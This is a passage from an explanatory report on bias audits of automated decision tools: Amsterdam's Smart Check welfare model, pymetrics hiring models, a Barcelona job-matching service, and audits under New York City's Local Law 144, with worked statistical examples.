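|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not worth investigating | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted data, half of the applications in each group are worth investigating. A model trained on these data gains nothing from inputs that only help to identify non-Western applicants, but it can still use inputs that help to distinguish applications worth investigating from the others within each group.

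In the city's test, the method made the share of applicants wrongly flagged almost equal between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

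The city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could appear to treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

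Weerts sees a more general problem with this kind of correction. A developer can often equalize selection rates in "a billion ways," and many of them have little to do with the reason for wanting equality.

### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot most likely ran from April to August 2023, because those months appear in accounts written after the city had evaluated it. These are Çapkurt (2025), *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG, het EVRM*, which draws on the city's final evaluation, and the city's project summary. Lighthouse Reports gives a June start, and the Algorithm Register gives April to July in an entry that describes the pilot as still under way.

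Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about a quarter. The application form included a notice about the algorithm and an opt-out option, which nobody used. Staff then followed a checklist to decide whether to refer each flagged application for investigation.

This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Both gaps had reversed since the first test.

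Lighthouse Reports and the city reached different conclusions about the model's usefulness. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and that the model was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city concluded in its final evaluation that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. It called the bias analysis inconclusive.

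It's hard to say who is right because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no independent caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. The city could have had caseworkers screen a random sample of the applications without seeing the model's scores, and investigated some unflagged applications too.

### Possible reasons for the new bias

The model had learned from people whom caseworkers already suspected, but in the pilot it scored everyone who applied. The applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in the earlier test. If the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was smaller in the pilot than in the training data, the weights meant to correct the bias could have been too strong and reversed it. This explains the bias against women less well, since the city hadn't corrected for sex.

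The flagging threshold was probably too low. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of real applications were, and the two populations were otherwise alike. An application that scored 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have raised the threshold to flag fewer applications, but that the threshold doesn't readily explain why the bias changed direction.

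Subjective labels could also have contributed. Whether a flag counts as wrong depends on the employee who checks it, and these checks had consequences for applicants in the pilot but not in the first test. If staff applied a different standard in the pilot, or cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily, the measured bias could have changed even if the model hadn't.

Some of the gap may be due to chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% gap would then mean the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in seven. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap by nationality as substantial, so chance may be a weaker explanation for that gap.

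Running both versions of the model on the pilot applications would help distinguish an overcorrection from a change in applicants. But staff mainly checked applications that the reweighted version flagged, so they wouldn't know whether many of the flags raised only by the original version were right. The available evidence isn't enough to identify a single cause.

### Whether fairness on one measure has to cost fairness on another

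Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports says that when base rates differ, reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

That goes further than the impossibility theorems, which show only that the measures can't all be equal. In a hypothetical example, a much more accurate model assesses 1,000 applicants in each group, with 600 non-Dutch and 470 Dutch applications worth investigating. The model flags 600 non-Dutch applicants, 90 of them wrongly, and 470 Dutch applicants, 70 wrongly.

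| Gap between the two groups | Smart Check's first version | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 13.0 points |
| Wrongly flagged share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.3 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 0.1 points |

Every gap is smaller, although the base rates are nearly the same. The false positive rates still differ by nine points, as expected from the theorems.

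Elzayn and Goldin's equation shows that the journalists' claim is closer to the truth for corrections that don't make a model more accurate. Reweighting changes how much each past case counts but gives the model no new information about applicants. A city that wants to narrow several gaps at once would do better to look for more informative inputs and more reliable labels.

### Auditing a model without seeing the data

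Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the model's code and documentation in early 2023, and the city provided them right away. The journalists also needed records of individual applicants to test the model for bias, but European privacy law prevented the city from sharing them.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the city sent back only totals. These included correct and incorrect flags by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, for the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could therefore compare error rates across groups, which they couldn't do in Rotterdam because they had no outcomes by group.

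This kind of remote access could work for other public agencies, but outsiders have to trust the agency to run the tests properly and report the results honestly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that Amsterdam had altered any numbers. However, the city couldn't recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to the same conclusions. Such checks would be more reliable if institutions stored their training data and procedures, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose.

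### The return to caseworkers

The city had also run its bias tests on the caseworkers' decisions, which few institutions do before they adopt an algorithm. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. The model wrongly flagged the same groups more often in the pilot.

This baseline let the city check whether the model was fairer than the process it would replace, instead of only comparing the model with perfect equality. The first version was more biased against vulnerable groups than caseworkers were, but the reweighted version looked fairer than caseworkers until the pilot.

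In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias." His claim went further than the city's own evaluation, which was inconclusive about whether the model discriminated. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the team needed about 12 more months of testing. The city council backed Groot Wassink's decision in April 2024, and caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves.

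Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, since their process was biased too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, criticized the city's requirement to rule out bias "with certainty," because no test can do that. In Çapkurt's view, the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimize the worst kinds.

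Supporters of the decision didn't think biased caseworkers justified using a biased model. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the group had always considered the existing process discriminatory. De Zwart advised the city that it hadn't shown enough need for the algorithm to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked what else the money could have paid for. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

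The case for stopping is strong if Lighthouse Reports is right that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding problems, since applicants would have borne the risks for little benefit. If the city's evaluation is right that the model worked better, the decision to stop depends on whether its bias was worse than the caseworkers', which the pilot couldn't establish. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

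## Pymetrics hiring tests, balanced overall and unequal job by job

The hiring-test company pymetrics used more than 500 models to screen applicants for 156 employers. It said it tested every model for bias before release, and an outside audit found that the testing worked as described. When researchers pooled all the models' recommendations, the results met the four-fifths rule for every racial group. In 2026 another team analyzed each job separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one job in ten.

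### How pymetrics scored applicants

Pymetrics started in 2013 and now belongs to Harver, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026). It assessed applicants with short online games, based on psychology experiments, instead of résumés. The games, which nobody wins or loses, record how people play to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability.

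Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describe how the company built a model for each job:

1. Pymetrics asked the employer what the job involved and how it judged good performance.
2. At least 50 employees who already did the job played the games.
3. Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish these employees from people picked at random from its database of past players.
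4. It tested the model for bias and changed it if necessary.
5. Applicants played the games, and the model scored how closely they resembled the employees.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the standard cutoff for a recommendation was 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants.

The model scored applicants on their similarity to current staff, which can preserve a group's past advantage. If most of a firm's analysts are white men, and white men tend to play some of the games differently from other people, the model may favor white men even if it has no data on race or sex. Wilson and colleagues found significant differences on a game measure in 18% to 33% of comparisons between racial groups, depending on the statistical test.

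To prevent this, pymetrics kept a separate test group of past players who had reported their race and sex. It ran each new model on this group and calculated the impact ratios. If the model failed the four-fifths rule, the software searched for a different combination of game measures that passed and still predicted well enough. If it found none, pymetrics released no model and went back to the employer to redefine the role or choose other employees to train the model on.

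### The audit that pymetrics paid for

In the summer of 2020, Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited this process. Pymetrics gave them its source code and the working files for seven completed models. Five came from a random sample that pymetrics itself drew from recent projects. The sixth was for a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with the data used to train and test it.

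The auditors confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that no model used race or sex as an input. They also tried to trick the system by posing as an employer and supplying distorted data, such as a sample of employees with too many white men. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model or produced one that satisfied the four-fifths rule.

The software did not stop a careless data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

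The auditors also checked how pymetrics handled missing game results, which were more common among Black players. The company filled each gap with the middle value for all players. This was the least accurate of the seven methods they tried, but the choice of method had little effect on whether the model passed the four-fifths rule.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of things they hadn't examined:

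- whether the four-fifths rule was the right standard
- whether models were fair to combinations of groups, such as Black women
- whether the games predicted how well someone would do a job
- the yearly bias checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use
- models customized for particular clients, some of which could replace the four-fifths rule with another standard

They also doubted whether the test group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. It included only people who had played the games for earlier clients and chosen to answer the survey.

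### How independent the audit was

Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three installments. The last payment was due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60, so the company had to pay in full before the report was due. Wilson and colleagues say it did. They also kept their tests secret from pymetrics while they worked.

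Pymetrics could review the report for 30 days before publication and ask the university to remove trade secrets, but it couldn't edit the findings. If any were negative, the company could start fixing the problem and have the report mention this. The lead auditor agreed not to take a job with a competitor, according to *Algorithm Audits*, the web page where the team explains these documents.

Wilson and colleagues considered working for free but decided against it, because few researchers could afford to do audits if everyone expected them to be unpaid.

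These terms removed the most obvious pressure on the auditors, which is to give a paying client good news. They did less about the audit's scope, which pymetrics and the auditors agreed on in advance. An honest auditor can report a pass because the contract left out the part of the system with the problem. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, and under the contract it could use the university's name in a press release announcing the project. The auditors later wrote up the work with pymetrics staff in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021).

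### Four million applications, job by job

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined what the models did in actual hiring. Pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. As in the earlier audit, the company could remove confidential information from the paper but couldn't veto its findings.

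Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a pooled analysis with similar results. But under the EEOC's guidelines, employers should look at each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues separately analyzed every position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

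| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

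About a tenth of the positions had adverse impact, but they account for a quarter of Black applications because they received many applications. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded at this stage. That is 29 for every 100 Black applications those positions received, so the typical gap was far wider than the four-fifths rule allows. The total shortfall for Asian applicants was larger, at 29,320, because they submitted about five times as many applications.

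Even grouping only similar jobs together hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. Among computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 limit, although one in six of those positions had adverse impact on them. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants only in the architecture and engineering group.

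### How a balanced total can hide unequal jobs

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75 for group Y |
| Job B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 for group X |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, even though the two groups have equal selection rates overall. A member of group Y who wanted job A gains nothing when job B favors other members of group Y. The harm is greater if job A pays more.

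Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described a similar pattern in HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the average would still look balanced. Bana said this was "roughly the pattern we found."

The missing recommendations amount to 7.45% of all Black applications, which is more than the 5.8-percentage-point gap between the overall Black and white recommendation rates. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because white applicants weren't the most recommended group in every position, but they suggest that results elsewhere offset some of the shortfall. Some positions may have favored Black applicants, or Black applicants may have applied more often to positions that recommended most people.

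Harver still publishes pooled results, as New York City's law on hiring tools allows. The auditing firm BABL AI passed the product in July 2025 using data from 2024. According to Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, every reported impact ratio was above 0.9, and Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any racial group large enough to compare. This may mean that the models have improved since 2022, but there are no results for individual positions, and the race of two-thirds of the applicants was unknown. BABL AI wrote that it had not certified the model as "bias-free," while Harver tells clients in its summary that its tools are "fair and unbiased."

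### Separating real gaps from luck

To check that a low impact ratio wasn't just luck, Bommasani and colleagues used a *z*-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that luck would typically produce:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the model treats both groups alike, *z* will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

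Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%), for an impact ratio of 0.75. The combined rate is 55%, so luck would typically produce a gap of about 6 points, and *z* is 0.15 divided by 0.061, or 2.5. This position has adverse impact. With a fifth as many applicants, 24 of 40 white and 9 of 20 Black applicants would be recommended. The ratio would be the same, but *z* would be only 1.1, so luck could easily explain the gap.

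Testing hundreds of positions creates another problem. If 800 positions were all perfectly fair, a test with a 5% error rate would still find a significant gap in about 40 of them. The researchers dealt with this using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. Each test first produces a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model treats both groups alike. The correction then works in three steps:

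1. Rank the positions from the smallest *p*-value to the largest.
2. Give each position a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5%.
3. Find the last position on the list whose *p*-value is within its limit. Count that position and every one above it as significant.

Suppose there are ten positions and the five smallest *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. All five would be significant without the correction. The correction sets their limits at 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so only the first three remain significant.

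The correction aims to keep the false discovery rate, here the average share of flagged positions that are really fair, to 5%. That would be about four of the 82 positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants. Before the correction, 136 positions were flagged for Black applicants, 75 for Asian applicants and 46 for Hispanic applicants. The correction cut the Hispanic figure to six, so most of those 46 gaps could have been due to chance. A much larger share of positions stayed flagged for Black and Asian applicants.

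The true error rate may be somewhat higher than 5%, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best in that position. The best result among several groups is partly luck, which makes the gap look wider. But the correction also discards some real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in practice, since the EEOC can investigate any employer whose positions show adverse impact.

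### Combinations of race and sex

The Northeastern auditors had agreed not to test combinations of groups. In the 2026 study, only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women as a whole. But Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and about half of these women applied to at least one such position. The corresponding share of applications for Black men was 35.43%.

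These shares aren't directly comparable with the 25.87% for all Black applicants, because each combination is compared with the best result among many smaller groups, which is a higher bar. Black women were in fact recommended slightly more often overall than Black men (53% compared with 52%). It is safer to conclude, as the researchers do, that the racial disparities are similar for men and women. Still, an auditor who tested only for sex would have found almost no sign of the disparities affecting Black women.

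### Why models that passed could fail in use

The two studies are compatible. Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics' models passed a bias test on the company's own test group, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to people who applied. A model can recommend equal shares of Black and white people in a general pool of past players but unequal shares of those who apply for a particular job, such as software developer in London. Customized models may also account for some of the gaps.

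Pymetrics' procedures called for separate tests of each position and location. The company told the auditors that if a yearly check found bias in a model already in use, it would retire the model and train a replacement. Those checks should have flagged at least some of the 82 positions, but the Northeastern audit didn't cover the checks, and the 2026 study doesn't report their results.

### Rejection by every model

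When many employers use the same vendor, they may all turn down the same people, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone whose style of play didn't suit one model carried the same results to the next. In 42 cases, different companies even used the same model.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants, that share would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, although only 522 people applied to that many.

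The researchers also ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited applicants to jobs similar to those they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

The models' decisions were clearly correlated, but it is less certain that the shared vendor was the cause. Independent employers who all valued the same skill would also tend to reject the same people. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. But the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing, so employers had far fewer differences in quality to agree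 on than they would among real applicants.

Workday, another large vendor, faces a related complaint in a lawsuit. HCAMag reports that Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, claims companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions.

### What the pymetrics data leave out

About 60% of applicants in the 2026 study didn't report their race, and the researchers had no names from which to estimate it. Many positions therefore had too few applicants of known race to test, so the researchers think they undercounted adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of positions with adverse impact. But the gaps they measured could be too large or too small if applicants who report their race play the games differently from those who don't.

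The researchers also had no measure of job performance, so they can't tell whether the models picked good workers, whether an employer could defend using them as a business necessity, or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Many of the positions weren't subject to US law, and only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States.

The data also don't show whom employers hired. The study treats a missing recommendation as a rejection, which is plausible given that positions averaged 2,404 applications each. But some employers sorted applicants into three or five levels instead of using a single cutoff.

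Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data. Pymetrics gave researchers access to its data and got bad publicity that companies can avoid by refusing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union does for very large online platforms.

### A Barcelona job service with near-equal totals

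Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then choose a shortlist to send to the employer. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of 0.93. But some kinds of jobs had wide gaps at the shortlisting stage.

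| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The ratio for women also differed by age. It was 0.94 among candidates aged 16 to 25 and 0.77 among those aged 46 to 55. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were missing from the data, so comparing selection rates could not show how the service treated them.

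Galdón-Clavell presents this as a case of equal overall figures hiding gaps within them, but that is only partly true, because the near-equal total is for hires and the gaps are in shortlisting. Overall shortlisting rates also favored men, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022, so an auditor could have found a gap without dividing the data by salary. The hiring figures are also weak, because the agency doesn't systematically record what happens after it sends out a shortlist.

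The audit also can't show what caused the gaps, because it had no data on candidates' skills or experience and TalentClue kept its ranking method secret. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. An EU research project paid for the audit, and here too the funding conditions limited the scope, restricting it to bias and fairness and leaving out privacy and governance.

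### The cost of dividing the data further

Dividing the data leaves fewer people in each group, so chance causes more false alarms. A significance test prevents most of them, but it also misses real bias. Suppose 50 white people and 15 Black people apply for a job, and the model recommends 29 of the white applicants and 5 of the Black applicants. The gap of 25 percentage points would not be statistically significant.

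In Barcelona, only 285 records were for non-binary candidates. Staff shortlisted 3.5% of them, or about ten, compared with 11.9% of men. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten shortlisted candidates are too few to estimate its true size precisely.

An auditor who divides the data in enough ways will find a gap somewhere, and one who chooses the divisions after seeing the results can make a system look either fair or unfair. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) propose that regulators decide who counts as comparable and which differences are legitimate before looking at the outcomes.

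They also warn against using the same cutoff everywhere. In simulations of decisions about people in different neighborhoods, a cutoff taken from another population flagged up to 21% of fair systems, when the intended rate was 5%. Setting the cutoff separately for each population lowered the false alarm rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but it also reduced the share of unfair systems caught from 27.4% to 22.4%. Most unfair systems passed either way, so passing an audit based on a small sample is weak evidence of fairness.

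US guidelines already set the job as the unit to test, so hiring auditors don't have to choose how to group the data. For jobs with few applicants, they could combine several years of data or pull uncertain estimates toward the average, as the threshold test does for police departments with few stops. Bana advises employers to require vendors, by contract, to report results for each position. She also suggests advancing a small random sample of the applicants a model would reject and tracking how they perform. This would supply the evidence on job performance that both pymetrics studies lacked.

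## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools

Pymetrics chose its auditors and agreed with them on what they would examine. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers must have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 5, 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithms.

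For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found few, and these often left out many applicants. Some used data that had little to do with the employer that published the audit.

### What the law requires

The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. An employer that uses such a tool has three duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026):

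- It must hire an independent auditor each year to calculate the tool's impact ratios.
- It must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- It must tell applicants in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the impact ratios from each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

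The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Hispanic women, but can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying. The law takes its categories from the annual federal report on employers' workforces. The EEOC has voted to stop collecting that report, so the city may have to write its own definitions.

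An employer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law sets no passing score. If a tool recommends Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. Rejected applicants could still cite the figure in a disparate-impact claim under other laws.

### Why so few employers have published an audit

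Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tools. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't easily check whether it's right. Employers also have a reason to reach that conclusion, because publishing a low impact ratio could help someone sue them.

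In an early survey, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recount. The results are hard to interpret because an employer without an audit may have broken the law or may not use a covered tool, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance."

Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated screening.

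There may be other audits that nobody has found. The city keeps no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and extracting the results. Some employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved it. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a follow-up in 2024. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place.

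### What the published audits show

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8 and so failed the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their 13 reports were above 0.8, which sounds much more reassuring. Both results can be true because each report contains many ratios. The other 4% is about 15 ratios, an average of slightly more than one per report.

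A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is biased. An audit can report ratios for two sexes, seven racial groups and 14 combinations of the two, and some of these groups are so small that chance could push their ratio below 0.8. The 2026 pymetrics study checked for this, but the law doesn't require auditors to do so.

The ratios can also be confusing. Auditors are supposed to compare every group with the most selected one, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. Most of these came from one auditing firm, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to use a different comparison group. For two tools, including one that detects plagiarism, a higher selection rate was worse for applicants. Gerchick and colleagues left those tools out of their analysis of the ratios.

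### Test data and pooled data

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry* that auditors should use historical data (records of real applicants) when they are available. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. The agency hasn't defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data. LexBlog reports that this was meant to leave room for best practices to develop.

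About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data were randomly generated scores. These don't depend on an applicant's race or sex, so choosing them for an audit makes every group appear to do about equally well, however the real tool treats them. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

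Historical data can mislead too, because the rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. According to the National Law Review, an employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. But the records it contributed may be a tiny part of the total.

Suppose an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.60. At other employers, the same tool selects 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,500 of 5,000 women. In the pooled data, it selects 2,550 of 5,100 men (50%) and 2,530 of 5,100 women (49.6%), a ratio of 0.99. The first employer can publish the pooled ratio as its audit.

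Readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these seemed to include some of the same results. Pooling data from several employers would explain this, and the law allows it. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of all the audits, so nobody could check those audits for the kind of gaps within individual jobs that pooled results hid at pymetrics.

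### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Several audits had far more applicants with missing information than without it. Auditors leave these applicants out of the impact ratios and only have to report how many there were. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* explains that employers may not use software to infer applicants' race or sex, so they can't use the approach researchers took with tax records.

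Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

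Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants (50%) and 27 of 60 Black applicants (45%), and the race of 16 other applicants is unknown. The published impact ratio for Black applicants would be 0.90. The table shows what the ratio could be if some of the 16 are Black and the white selection rate stays at 50%.

| Assumption | Black applicants | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
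| Leave out the 16 | 60 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Same racial mix as known applicants (6 of the 16 are Black) | 66 | 27 to 33 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| All 16 are Black | 76 | 27 to 43 | 0.71 to 1.13 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule if the applicants whose race is unknown have the same racial mix as the others, but it could fail if they are all Black.

When Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the unknown applicants to one group at a time, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group and that the tool rejected all of them. It can't be true of every group at once, because each calculation assigns the same people to a different group. Small groups raise the figure further. If an audit includes only two Native Hawaiian applicants, a handful of unknown applicants could change that group's ratio to almost any value.

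If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure still assumes that the tool rejected every unknown member of the group in question. But the assumption about the mix may be too optimistic, because research on demographic data suggests that people who don't give their race or sex differ from those who do. Both percentages show how little a reader can learn from a published ratio of 0.90 when many applicants are missing from it, but neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

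Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, since they usually have that data. If the tool in the example selected 8 of the 16, the worst possibility is that the 8 it rejected were Black and the 8 it selected were white. The lowest possible ratio would then be 0.74 instead of 0.71. This is a small improvement, and collecting better data would help more.

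Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found that missing data sometimes matter less than they seem to. In tests on census data, hiding people's race and sex changed which model an audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit on a different random sample with complete data changed the recommendation in 54%. This finding doesn't settle the problem in New York, because Tomar hid race and sex only from the models and still used everyone's race and sex to measure fairness. New York's auditors don't have that information for the people they leave out.

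### Why the median can hide a gap

For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers would advance half of their applicants, so the comparison can miss a gap at the cutoff they use. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
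|---|---|---|---|
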